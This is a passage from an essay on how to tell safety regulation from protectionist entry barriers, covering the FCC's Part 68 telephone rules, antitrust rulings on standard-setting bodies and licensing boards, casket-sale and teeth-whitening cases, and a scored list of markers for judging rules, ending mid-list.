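In 1975 the FCC decided to let customers connect any equipment it had registered, and the programme survived court challenges in 1977. The rules are known as Part 68, after their place in federal regulations.

Part 68 is built on a short list of harms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* defines harm as any of these:

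- electrical hazards to telephone companies' staff
- damage to telephone companies' equipment
- malfunction of their billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the equipment's user and the person at the other end of the call.

The last item is the Hush-A-Phone principle written into a definition. The rules allow a telephone that makes its owner sound bad, because the owner can stop using it, but they prohibit one that adds noise to the neighbours' calls.

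The programme was a form of type approval. Manufacturers had to show that a model met the technical specifications, but they did not need AT&T's consent or a protective device from AT&T. A manufacturer that found registration too burdensome could keep selling equipment for use with the old protective devices.

Type approval doesn't address AT&T's concern about poor installation and maintenance, which Part 68 deals with after the sale. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a telephone company may temporarily cut off a line if equipment on it is causing harm or is about to. It must promptly tell the customer, allow a chance to fix the problem, and explain how to complain to the FCC. The incumbent keeps a power it needs in an emergency, but it has to identify a harm, and the FCC can review its decision.

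#### The same rule for AT&T

The FCC required AT&T to register its own equipment too. According to the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the agency reasoned that if only some competitors had to register, the others could use the registration and complaint procedures against them.

Judge Widener, who dissented, thought that requiring Bell's own equipment to pass the test had nothing to do with safety. Bell equipment had been on the lines for about a hundred years, and nobody had explained why it had suddenly become a danger. He was probably right that the FCC's motive was competition, but he overlooked a safety benefit. A company that must pass its own test has little reason to make the test harder than safety requires.

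The rule was not as equal as it sounds, because the FCC exempted almost all of the telephone companies' existing equipment. This exemption was less suspicious than most grandfathering because the equipment had a long record on the network, and competitors could use a simplified procedure for equipment already in use.

The exemption also saved a lot of money. The Bell System first estimated that compliance would cost it $350 million. After the FCC simplified the programme, Bell cut the estimate to $94 million for the first year. The FCC called the original figure unsupported and noted that it came from a consistent opponent. Competitors had costs too, and one manufacturer claimed that redesigning its products could cost $500,000.

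The strongest objection to letting customers connect their own equipment concerned the price of home service more than safety. Telephone companies charged more than cost for business equipment and extension telephones, and state regulators used the surplus to keep home service cheap. An association of state regulators estimated that the change would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The Fourth Circuit majority answered that states could pay for cheap home service in other ways, such as higher charges for business lines.

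Subsidizing home telephones may be good policy, but the protective devices were an odd way to pay for it. According to the FCC, the telephone companies had justified the devices solely as protection against technical harm. That justification no longer held once other methods could prevent the harm.

### What happened to the network, prices and entry

Twenty years later, the evidence on harm was favorable but indirect. The FCC's *Connection of Customer-Provided Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (1997) reported that failures in the vibration, temperature and humidity tests had been negligible over the previous ten years, and it dropped those tests. It also added an electrical surge test to make equipment more likely to survive lightning storms. These laboratory results don't measure how many workers were injured or how many calls were ruined.

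The telephone companies' behaviour is more persuasive. Nobody opposed the 1997 changes, and the supporters included Ameritech and NYNEX, two regional companies created by the 1984 break-up of the Bell System. They owned networks that bad equipment could damage, and they no longer belonged to the company that made the telephones. If registered equipment had been causing serious trouble, they would have had good reason to say so.

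The evidence on prices is much thinner. The FCC's 1997 claim that aligning American and Canadian standards would make equipment cheaper was only a prediction. The 1977 court case ended before the programme got going, so it can't show whether bills rose as state regulators had forecast. A simple comparison of prices before and after 1977 wouldn't settle the question either, because electronics of all kinds were getting cheaper and the Bell System broke up seven years later.

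Market entry is better documented, though mostly through anecdotes and lawsuits. Litton, which sold business telephone systems, entered the market after Carterfone, later left it, and sued AT&T. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith to keep competitors out, and awarded Litton more than $90 million before the automatic tripling of antitrust damages. The Second Circuit upheld the award in 1983. Because an appeals court has to read the evidence in the winner's favour, the ruling means that a reasonable jury could have believed Litton, but it doesn't prove what AT&T's managers were thinking.

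The case shows how the eight-year delay benefited the telephone company. The FCC eventually rejected the protective devices, but too late to help Litton.

### From registration to the maker's word

Requirements for telephone equipment grew much less than those for Illinois barbers, which grew for decades. The 1975 programme had 112 pages of procedures and specifications, and 25 years later the technical criteria took up about 130 pages. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) then replaced those criteria with a few pages of principles.

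The FCC kept its ban on the listed harms and still required telephone companies to connect equipment that complies. It handed the detailed criteria to a private council, which publishes standards written by accredited industry bodies. A manufacturer can now either ask a private certifier to approve its equipment or issue a "supplier's declaration of conformity", a formal statement to customers and the council that the equipment meets the criteria.

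Giving an industry body responsibility for standards could recreate the original problem, because established manufacturers might write criteria that suit their own products. The FCC required the council to have a balanced membership and barred it from changing the substance of the standards it publishes. Anyone who thinks a criterion is unfair can appeal to the FCC. The agency also relied on the self-interest of manufacturers and telephone companies, which both need a working network.

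Europe also moved equipment approval away from telephone companies. In many countries the telephone company was a state monopoly that sold equipment and also approved its competitors' models. A European Community directive of 1988 required governments to transfer approval to bodies independent of anyone selling telecommunications goods or services. In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Belgium's telephone monopoly and GB-Inno-BM, a retailer that sold cheap unapproved telephones. It held that a company that sells telephones can't also set the specifications and approve competitors' models, because it could then choose its competitors.

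From April 2000, a later directive let manufacturers declare for themselves that telephones and most radio equipment met the requirements. The American and European systems had both once required a competitor's approval, and they came to accept the manufacturer's own declaration within about a year of each other.

### Where a declaration may not be enough

Telephone equipment is easier to regulate than radio transmitters because the company can usually find a line that is causing trouble and disconnect it. A badly made transmitter can disrupt strangers' equipment, or an emergency channel, without anyone knowing where the interference comes from.

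Weak security is worse in this respect. A home router with a weak password may work perfectly for its owner while criminals use it to attack other people's computers. The owner has little reason to pay for a safer one, so the demand test misses this kind of harm to third parties.

European rules have tightened for this reason. Since August 2025, makers of internet-connected radio equipment have had to build in protections for networks and, in many cases, for personal data and against fraud. A manufacturer that fully follows the official European standards may declare its own compliance. One that departs from them must pay a notified body to check the product, so the burden falls mainly on firms with unusual designs. Some of those firms will be careless, but others will have found a better method that the standards don't yet cover.

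In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising test laboratories and certifiers owned or controlled by companies and foreign governments that it considers a threat to national security. The concern is reasonable, because a hostile laboratory could pass equipment with a hidden weakness. But the rule excludes laboratories because of who owns or controls them, and some of them may test equipment very well. Manufacturers that relied on them have to go elsewhere, which costs a small importer more, relative to its sales, than a large firm with its own laboratory.

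The 1977 approach is also harder to apply to security. Any competent engineer can measure the voltage a telephone puts on a line and get the same answer next year, but a router that passes every security test today may fail next month, when somebody discovers a new way to break into it. Checking such products before sale therefore isn't enough, and manufacturers also have to keep supplying fixes after people have bought them.

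## How do courts and trade rules look for protectionism in disguise?

Judges and legislators usually have less evidence than the FCC had when it replaced AT&T's protective device, after two engineering studies and years of complaints. A licence may be new, or a board may have shut an entrant out before it served any customers, so there are no injuries or prices to compare. Judges and legislators therefore look at what they can see immediately, such as who made the decision, how they made it, and whether a milder rule would have been enough. These tests expose some disguised barriers quite well, but they do much less about a rule that protects nobody and that its makers sincerely believe in.

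### Dentists deciding who may whiten teeth

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth for a fee in the 1990s. By 2003 people without a dental licence were doing it for less, some of them from kiosks in shopping malls, and dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. By law, six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists.

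A dentist ran the board's investigation, and the board's hygienist and consumer representative took no part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also advised mall operators to consider evicting the kiosks. The whiteners left the market. The state's dental law didn't mention whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed the law. The board sent letters, which needed nobody's approval, instead of suing the whiteners or writing a formal rule that an independent commission would review.

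The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board. Competitors who agree to drive out a rival normally break antitrust law, but since a 1943 case about California raisins that law has not applied to a state's own policies. The board argued that it was exempt because it was part of the state. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3 in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change them. The state must actually use its power to supervise, and the supervisor can't be active in the same market.

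The majority reasoned that people with two loyalties can confuse them without noticing, so the board's make-up is reason enough for supervision. It did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Courts therefore don't need proof of intent, which is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

Justice Alito, dissenting, accepted that licensing has often served the interests of licence holders, but denied that antitrust law was the remedy. He pointed out that practitioners had staffed medical and dental boards since before the antitrust laws existed, and that even the raisin programme in the 1943 case took effect only if 65% of the growers approved it. He also thought the new test vague, because it left unclear whether the board would have needed supervision if all its dentists had been orthodontists who never whitened teeth. Later in 2015, FTC staff issued guidance that treated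 anyone licensed by a board as an active participant in the market it regulates, which would include those orthodontists.

Alito's practical worry is harder to dismiss. A dental board made up of accountants would have no reason to favour dentists, but it would know little about dentistry. Supervision is a compromise, since it keeps the experts on the board and gives someone else the final decision.

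The ruling covers only who decides, and the majority said it was not judging whether the conduct was wise. The FTC had also found plenty of evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. But a useless ban would still be exempt from antitrust law if a properly supervised board issued it, or if the legislature passed it at the dentists' request.

### When a rival helps run the safety test

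Private bodies write many safety standards, and their approval can matter as much as a licence. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal on those that passed. An Illinois company's ceramic burner for heating houses had no seal. The company's complaint, Radiant Burners (1958), alleged that the tests followed no objective standard and that competitors sat on the committee that decided the results. It also alleged that two gas distributors in the association refused to supply gas for the burner, which would have made a voluntary certificate close to pre-market approval.

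In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court revived a case that the lower courts had dismissed. It decided only that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate antitrust law. It did not find that the tests were rigged or that the burner was safe.

The facts came out more fully in a case about boilers. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell below a certain level. In 1971 a new entrant, Hydrolevel, won a major customer from the established maker, McDonnell & Miller, according to ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011). Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

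A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and the company then wrote to the society to ask whether a device with such a delay complied. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on the society's stationery and signed by one of its employees, in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.

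The worry about delay had some basis, because water keeps falling while the device waits. But if a boiler can lose at most half an inch during the delay, mounting the device half an inch higher solves the problem. An honest answer would have explained that. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) held the society liable even though the men had not acted for its benefit. Customers had trusted the answer because of the society's reputation, and the society was best placed to stop people from abusing that reputation. Excusing the society unless it had approved the scheme would have rewarded it for not looking for abuse.

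#### A vote in a packed hall

The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings, but not plastic. A maker of plastic conduit proposed a change, and one of the association's expert panels approved it. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Steel companies signed up 230 new members to vote against it, including a sales director's wife, and it lost 394 to 390.

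A jury awarded the plastic firm $3.8 million in damages before tripling, according to Judge Lumbard's opinion for the appeals court. In their defence, the steel makers pointed out that they had broken none of the association's rules. They also argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying government, which antitrust law permits even when the lobbyist wants to crush a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both defences in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Legislators answer to the public, and everyone expects the people who lobby them to be partisan, but people rely on a private safety code because they think its authors judged the product on its merits.

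One of the fears about plastic conduit, that it might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes, had a scientific basis. The ruling condemns the way the steel makers got their result, but it doesn't settle whether that fear was justified. Whether a meeting was packed doesn't determine whether the standard it adopted is sound.

This protection has limits. The same companies could lawfully have asked every state legislature to ban plastic conduit. A court also needs evidence, such as a letter or an influx of new members, and it won't find any if incumbents simply know more than anyone else on the committee and sincerely prefer the kind of product they already make.

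### Monks, coffins and the purpose of a law

Challengers who can't attack the process can attack the rule itself, but American courts require little justification for economic regulations. Under "rational basis" review, a law survives if a judge can think of a legitimate purpose it might reasonably serve. The legislature need not have had that purpose in mind or have evidence that the law serves it. Restrictions on who may sell coffins test the limits of this approach because it is hard to name a danger that a badly sold coffin poses to anyone.

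The 38 Benedictine monks of St. Joseph Abbey in Louisiana began making coffins for sale in 2007. Louisiana let only licensed funeral directors sell coffins, and the state board moved to stop the abbey before it had sold one. According to PJ Media's *Burying Bad Regulation* (2013), the monks would have needed a building with a layout parlour, a display room for six coffins and embalming facilities, and a full-time funeral director. The director needed 30 hours of college credit and a year's apprenticeship, and had to pass an exam.

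Judge Higginbotham (2013), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that the ban was unconstitutional. Louisiana did not require anyone to be buried in a coffin and set no standards for making one, and residents could build their own or order one online from another state. A funeral director's licence therefore guaranteed nothing about the coffin. The board also claimed to be protecting grieving customers from unfair sales tactics, but in 2008 the FTC had found no evidence that independent coffin sellers caused significant harm to consumers, and giving funeral homes the whole trade made overcharging easier. The court wrote that judges owe legislatures deference but need not "accept nonsensical explanations for regulation" (quoted in Christianity Today, *Monks Allowed To Undercut Undertakers on Caskets Post-Hurricane Katrina*, 2013).

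Nine years earlier, in *Powers v. Harris* (2004), Oklahoma had won a nearly identical case against online coffin sellers. Its premises rules, much like Louisiana's, required an embalming room and space for viewing the dead, which online sellers had little use for. The trial court found that less than 5% of the required training bore directly on selling coffins. The Tenth Circuit still ruled for the state, holding that protecting an industry within the state is a legitimate aim in itself. Chief Judge Tacha wrote that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does not forbid Oklahoma from limiting coffin sales to funeral directors.

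There is a serious argument for her view. Nearly every law helps some people at others' expense, and an unelected judge who strikes down the ones that look like favours is redoing the legislature's work. Judge Tymkovich voted for the same result but rejected her reasoning. He warned that it came close to upholding every protectionist law automatically, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Appeals Court Approves Naked Economic Protectionism*. The institute is the law firm that represented the sellers, but the criticism looks logically right, because if enriching funeral directors is a lawful aim, a law that enriches them is rational by definition.

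*Casket Protectionism* (University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2018) explains that the Sixth Circuit had already struck down a third state's coffin law. In October 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear Louisiana's appeal, so whether a state may protect an industry for its own sake still depends on where the seller lives. In 2015 the Second Circuit upheld Connecticut's rule that only a dentist could shine a whitening lamp into a customer's mouth, although customers could hold the lamp themselves. Most of the panel agreed with the Tenth Circuit that protectionism is a legitimate state interest. North Carolina's dentists had lost in the Supreme Court a few months earlier over much the same service, because the test there was who had made the decision to restrict it.

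The two approaches to protectionism differ less than they seem to. Even under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a state wins if it can offer a plausible safety reason, which is easy for most occupations. The accountants' 150-hour rule would pass because an extra year of study might make better accountants, and the court wouldn't ask whether it had. People whose work consists of speech can sometimes get a stricter test by invoking the First Amendment, as the nonprofit Upsolve tried to do in *Upsolve v. James*.

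Texas judges have gone further under their state's constitution. Texas required eyebrow threaders, who remove hair with a loop of cotton thread, to complete 750 hours of beauty training, of which as many as 320 had nothing to do with threading or hygiene. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the requirement as oppressive. The court did not need to find that anyone had meant to shut threaders out, so its test is one of the few that can invalidate a sincere but useless rule. The challenge succeeded because lawyers could count the irrelevant hours. A course that was entirely about threading but taught nothing of value would have been harder to attack.

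### Would a milder rule do?

Judges are stricter when a state shuts out sellers from elsewhere. In 2005 the Supreme Court rejected laws that let local wineries ship wine to customers but barred out-of-state wineries from doing the same. The states said they were keeping wine from minors, but the Court wanted evidence that a less discriminatory rule would fail. *Buried Online*, by Agarwal and Ellig, suggests that the same reasoning could help people who want to buy coffins online.

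The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory product standards. Article 2.2 lets governments pursue aims such as health and safety, but a standard must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve them. A complaining country usually has to name a less restrictive alternative that would achieve as much. If a ban on a product prevented 100 injuries a year and a warning label would prevent 70, the label wouldn't count as an alternative, even if it blocked much less trade, because governments may choose how much safety they want.

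A rule that favours domestic producers can still pass this test, as a dispute over cigarettes shows. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to young smokers, such as clove, but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes made up about a quarter of the American market and came mostly from American factories, while clove cigarettes made up about 0.1% and came mostly from Indonesia. Indonesia complained, but its claim under Article 2.2 failed. The panel found good evidence that banning flavours could reduce youth smoking, and Indonesia had listed milder measures without showing that they would work as well.

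Indonesia won under Article 2.1, which forbids treating imports worse than similar domestic products. The United States argued that banning menthol might overwhelm clinics with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. In 2012 the Appellate Body, the organization's highest tribunal, was not persuaded, because menthol smokers are addicted to nicotine and could still buy ordinary cigarettes. The ban was a real health measure, and the sign of protectionism was its exemption for the domestic industry.

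These rules protect foreign producers, so a start-up can't use them against an established firm in its own country. Enforcement has also weakened, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

#### Checking a licence before it exists

A 2018 European Union directive requires member states to test whether a new or changed restriction on entering a profession is proportionate before they adopt it. They must identify the risk, explain why existing rules don't deal with it, and support their reasons with evidence, in figures where possible. The directive also bars them from justifying a restriction on purely economic grounds.

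The directive's most useful provision applies where the only risk is to the customer. Governments must then consider whether something less than reserving the work to licence holders would be enough, such as protecting a professional title. Friedman made much the same distinction between harm to customers and harm to others. The directive's weakness is that each government assesses its own proposals. The assessment is supposed to be objective and independent, but a ministry that has already promised a profession its licence may have little trouble writing a favourable one.

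Some American states have a similar procedure, called a sunrise review. Before the legislature votes on a new licence, officials ask what harm the unlicensed work has done and whether registration, inspections or ordinary consumer law could prevent it. A 2022 Institute for Justice study of nearly 500 reviews from 15 states found that about four in five did not recommend a licence. The institute campaigns against licensing, but state officials wrote the reviews. The result also fits Kleiner and Soltas's finding that occupations few states license are poor candidates for licensing.

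Sunrise reviews are only advice, and legislatures sometimes create the licence anyway. Legislators might also have rejected many of the proposals without a review, so the four-in-five figure doesn't measure how many licences the reviews prevented. Still, of the procedures here, a sunrise review is best suited to a sincere but useless rule, because the reviewer asks for evidence of harm and doesn't need to show that anyone meant to protect incumbents. Because it relies on evidence of harm, it can miss rare disasters, as customer ratings can.

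Reviewing a licence early matters because states rarely repeal one. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years in which a state removed an occupation's licence.

In March 2025 the Justice Department set up a task force to find state and federal rules that restrict competition. In April the president ordered federal agencies to list their own anticompetitive regulations, including licensing and accreditation requirements that unduly limit competition, and the FTC asked the public for examples. The order covers only federal rules, but states issue most occupational licences. When a legislature has written the restriction itself, the exemption that North Carolina's dentists lost still applies, and the FTC and the Justice Department can do little more than argue for repeal.

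## Which markers separate a protective rule from an entry barrier?

Officials who run a sunrise review have to judge a licence before anyone holds one, so they look for markers in the proposal itself. A marker is an observable feature of a rule, or of its effects, that makes it more or less likely that the rule protects the public rather than incumbents. The cases so far suggest eight markers.

| Marker | What points towards protection of the public |
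|---|---|
| Named harm | The rule's makers identify a particular harm and cite evidence of it |
| Same bar | Incumbents have to meet the same test as entrants |
| Outcome over identity | Good performance is enough to pass, whatever group the applicant belongs to |
| Independent judge | The people who decide don't compete with the applicant |
| Passable path | An entrant can pass at a cost and in a time that fit the risk |
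| Limited reach | The rule covers only the point where the harm arises, and its makers considered milder rules |
| Learning | Officials collect results, withdraw bad approvals and revisit the rule |
| Measured effect | Harm falls or quality rises, and supply doesn't collapse |

The list is a synthesis that no statute or study sets out in this form. It is based partly on the cases used to test it below, so it was bound to fit them fairly well.

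This section leaves out one popular marker, who asked for the rule, because requests from the occupation itself are too common to distinguish good licences from bad ones. In *Too Many Licenses*, Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper (2022) found that occupational associations had prompted at least 83% of the sunrise reviews they studied and consumer advocates only 4%.

Anyone can check the first seven markers against a draft law, a budget and a list of board members. Before the rule takes effect, the cost of passing is an estimate and learning is only a promise. Measured effect can't be checked until the rule has been in force for some time.

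### Seven markers to check in advance

#### Named harm

One marker of a protective rule is an identifiable harm. The midwifery laws dealt with childbed fever, but nobody could identify a danger from badly sold coffins. All 15 state sunrise laws that Sanchez and colleagues examined require some showing of harm, but only six require evidence that the harm has already happened. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Regulation of Health Professions*, the potential for harm must be "easily recognizable and not remote". Colorado's reviewers look for specific complaints, in their own state and elsewhere, about conduct serious enough for a licence holder to be penalised.

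The simplest check is to ask for the list of cases of harm and how many jobs or products they came from. A missing list is weaker evidence of an entry barrier when the activity is new, because an activity with few customers may not have harmed anyone yet.

A real harm can also be used to justify an unnecessary rule. Bad equipment could damage the telephone network, but that didn't prove that competitors needed AT&T's device. In *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1981), an antitrust case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judge said the government's evidence tended to show that AT&T never found empirical support for the device. He ruled before AT&T had presented its own evidence, so this was not a final finding.

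#### Same bar

A protective rule holds incumbents and new entrants to the same standard, as the FCC did when it made AT&T register its own new telephones. Rules usually fail this test by grandfathering incumbents. The Washington State Legislature asks whether exempt practitioners will have to qualify later. An exemption that expires is easier to defend than a permanent one.

A rule can set the same requirements for everyone and still favour incumbents. Everyone who sold coffins in Louisiana needed the same licence and premises, but funeral directors already had both for their main business. It helps to compare what incumbents and newcomers would each have to do that they aren't already doing.

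#### Outcome over identity

In 2016 Georgia passed a law that let only holders of one private certificate work as lactation consultants, who help mothers breastfeed. Mary Jackson had done the job for decades in an Atlanta hospital and had taught doctors to do it, but she held a different certificate. She and more than 800 others would have had to stop work. The licence required about two years of college courses and more than 300 hours of supervised practice, and it gave Jackson no way to prove she was already competent.

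The professional association for holders of the favoured certificate had lobbied for the law. In 2013, Georgia's own reviewers had recommended against a licence. A lawsuit put the licence on hold. Sanchez and colleagues present Jackson's side, since their publisher, the Institute for Justice, represents her.

One marker is whether a competent applicant from outside the favoured group has any way to pass. A rule may have good reason to offer none. Nobody can wait to see how a surgeon's patients fare before deciding whether to let her operate, so years of training have to stand in for results. But training is a poor substitute if the extra years have no connection to the harm the rule is meant to prevent, as with the 150-hour education requirement for accountants.

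#### Independent judge

North Carolina's dentists and AT&T both ruled on competitors. *The Protection Paradox* (Chhe and Murdock, 2026) gives a more recent example. The paper comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns and litigates for less regulation. Federal workplace rules require anyone who modifies an aerial lift, a machine that raises workers on a platform, to have the change certified as safe. The lift's manufacturer or an "equivalent entity", such as a testing laboratory, can certify it.

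Forrest Hester, an electrician who had seen falling tools injure workers, designed a net that runs along a lift's arm to catch dropped tools. Chhe and Murdock report that a manufacturer asked him for samples, a lower price, design changes and more tests, and then stopped replying. His customers withdrew. The rules set no deadline for the manufacturer, didn't require it to give reasons and gave Hester no way to appeal.

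Chhe and Murdock say that the manufacturer's motive doesn't matter, and they are right when it comes to judging the procedure. But they give no test results to show whether the net was safe, which does matter. They acknowledge that modifications can make a lift unstable, and a manufacturer might reasonably worry about being sued over somebody else's net.

Two things to check are who employs the people who decide, including outside advisers and laboratories, and what happens if they never reach a decision. Washington also asks how many "public members" a proposed board would have, which the law defines as people who have never belonged to the profession or been married to a member and have no financial interest in it. Independent decision-makers may lack expertise, as the FCC did when it relied on RCA's advice about FM radio.

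#### Passable path

A route that the law allows may be too expensive to use. The "equivalent entity" was supposed to let Hester bypass the manufacturer, but Chhe and Murdock put the cost at thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for each model of lift, and a certificate for one model rarely covers another.

Suppose certification costs $20,000 per model and an inventor wants to cover ten models. If he expects to sell 500 nets, the $200,000 bill adds $400 to each one. For a large firm that sells 20,000, it would add only $10. Suppose also that one uncertified net in 10,000 causes an accident that costs $2 million, and that certification prevents all such accidents. The check is then worth $200 a net, half of what it costs the inventor. If engineers could test two representative models and apply the results to the other eight, his cost would fall to $80 a net, which is less than the check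 is worth.

AT&T's protective device failed a similar comparison because it often cost more than customers saved by buying a competitor's equipment, according to the Cato Institute's *Deregulating Telecommunications*. Once a scheme is running, the best evidence of whether it blocks entry is how many new firms have passed and how long they took.

Expense alone doesn't prove that a path to certification is too hard, as the stent trials showed, and a cheap, quick path may mean only that the test is worthless.

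#### Limited reach

Governments inspect restaurant kitchens to prevent food poisoning, but no American state licenses restaurant cooks. Sanchez and colleagues cite these inspections as an example of a rule aimed at the harm itself. Washington State law matches the type of regulation to the problem. It recommends stricter civil and criminal liability where existing law doesn't stop the harm, and inspections for hazardous services, if possible of the business rather than its employees. Registration should be enough where the threat is relatively small. Certification is for work where consumers have good reason to rely on the practitioner, and licensing is for cases where nothing else would be adequate.

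One way to check whether a rule is too broad is to ask which injuries would return if the state dropped each requirement. A rule can also be too narrow, and incumbents may be the reason, as with the menthol exemption from the American ban on flavoured cigarettes.

#### Learning

One marker of a protective rule is continued review after approval. This requires a budget for collecting results, a power to withdraw approvals and a date for reconsidering the rule itself. The 510(k) process falls short because a recalled device can still serve as the predicate for a new one. The Washington State Legislature asks whether a licence will expire and whether renewal will require more than a fee. It also says nobody has proved that refresher courses for licence holders are an effective way of improving care, and it wants evidence from anyone who proposes to make them compulsory.

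Promises of review are easy to make. Florida, Maine, Minnesota, South Carolina and Utah never formally repealed their sunrise laws but rarely issue written reports. Data collection can also help incumbents if they own the data, as the contact lens makers did.

### Measured effect

A rule's measured effect is the only direct marker of whether it leaves the public better off. To compare places with and without the rule, researchers need data on supply as well as harm.

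Suppose an unlicensed trade injures 10 clients in every 1,000. The state introduces a licence, and licensed providers injure only 6 in 1,000. But the licence also makes the service more expensive, so a fifth of clients turn to friends or do the job themselves, and 30 in 1,000 of them get hurt. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.8 per 1,000, up from 10 before the licence. A regulator that counted only the clients of licensed providers would report a 40% improvement. With these numbers, the licence makes people safer overall only if fewer than one client in six stops hiring a provider.

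A rule may also look useless because it works so well that people have forgotten the harm it prevents. This possibility is hard to exclude without comparing the results to those in a place that never had the rule.

### Seven rules with known results

The table scores seven rules on the markers. "Part" means the rule meets the marker in some respects or places, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

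| Rule | Named harm | Same bar | Outcome over identity | Independent judge | Passable path | Limited reach | Learning | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's protective device | part | no | no | no | part | no | part | No sign of less harm; rivals' costs rose |
| Part 68 registration | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | No sign of more harm; easier entry |
| Midwife licensing | yes | part | part | part | yes | yes | part | Mothers' deaths fell 7–8% |
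| Accountants' 150-hour rule | no | no | no | part | part | part | ? | Fewer accountants, apparently no better |
| Stent approval | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | part | Trials near the best length; fewer stents |
| 510(k) predicates | part | part | part | yes | part | yes | no | Easier entry for similar devices; some flaws passed on |
| Coffin sales licences | no | part | no | no | no | no | ? | No significant harm to prevent |

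The markers give the expected results at the extremes. Part 68 and stent approval score well and seem to have worked, while the coffin laws score badly and protected nobody. AT&T's device and the 150-hour rule also score poorly. The 510(k) process has a mixed score and a mixed record.

The midwifery laws saved mothers' lives and have the clearest benefit of the seven. Yet they look worse on paper than Part 68 or stent approval, because doctors had campaigned for them and some of them exempted experienced midwives. Ranking the rules by how many times each scored "yes" would put the midwifery laws below Part 68, the telephone rule.

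The scores also benefit from hindsight. Anyone who scores Mississippi's test of a midwife's character and cleanliness as a "passable path" already knows that fewer mothers died. A fair trial would ask several people to score rules whose results they didn't know, then check how often their scores matched one another and the outcome. Nobody has done this for these eight markers. Seven cases, most of them chosen because good evidence exists, are not enough to estimate an error rate.

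### When the markers disagree

Table saws are a good example. In 2003, people associated with SawStop, a company with technology that detects contact with a finger, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a mandatory standard (CPSC, 2023). The commission's 2017 proposal would have required saws to cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe that stood in for a finger (CPSC, 2025). In August 2025, the commission announced it was dropping the rule.

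Ferguson (2025), writing as chairman of the FTC, supported the withdrawal. He called SawStop the technology's sole patent holder and said the company was using the rule to eliminate competition. He credited recent press coverage with revealing the company's role, although the commission's notice had described it two years earlier.

Several markers favour the saw rule. The harm is severe and well documented, with more than 50,000 injuries a year, according to a statement in the CPSC's minutes. Any technology that kept the cut under 3.5 mm would have passed, and the commission doesn't compete with saw makers. But SawStop already had a saw with such technology, and competitors might have needed its patents to make their own. SawStop offered to give one key patent to the public once the rule took effect, according to its announcement in Industry Today. Whether this would have opened the market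 depends on what its other patents covered.

With no measured effect, the harm should weigh most, and doubt about patents should be a reason to change the rule rather than withdraw it. Suppose the technology adds $400 to the price of a saw and prevents one amputation for every 200 saws sold, a cost of $80,000 per amputation prevented. If $200 of the $400 is a patent royalty, the protection costs only $40,000 per amputation prevented and the rest goes to the patent holder. A government could reduce that payment by making cheap patent licences a condition of the rule, whereas withdrawing the rule would end the protection along with the royalty.

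The same reasoning suggests a rough order of weight. Good evidence of a measured effect should outweigh the other seven markers, because they are only ways of guessing at that effect. Without such evidence, the seriousness of the harm and whether victims could have foreseen it should come next. A serious, hidden danger can justify a slow, expensive approval process. If the harm is minor or customers can easily judge it, little justifies unequal standards or a certifier who competes with the applicant.

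Those two faults matter even in a rule that does some good, because they give a trade the motive and power to keep making entry harder, as Rottenberg predicted. The midwifery laws might have been better if their exemptions had expired, and a legislature could have done that while keeping the licence.

### How the list compares with published criteria

Washington's 1983 law comes closest to this list. It covers harm, exemptions, the make-up of the board, routes of entry, cost and milder alternatives, as well as whether the proposed standards are stricter than safe practice requires. But it doesn't require anyone to check whether the harm fell after the licence was introduced.

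The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* starts with a rule's effect on competition. Governments use it to identify rules for closer review because they limit the number of firms, what firms may do or their incentives to compete, and then to look for alternatives that would achieve the same aim. The American executive order of April 2025 also starts with competition. None of the six categories of rule that Ferguson had to list under it mentions the harm a rule prevents, except as implied by words like "unnecessary" and "unduly". A rule that saves thousands of lives could therefore belong on the list, depending on how "unduly" is interpreted.

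Chhe and Murdock describe five elements of what they call the protection paradox:

- The government has a legitimate aim.
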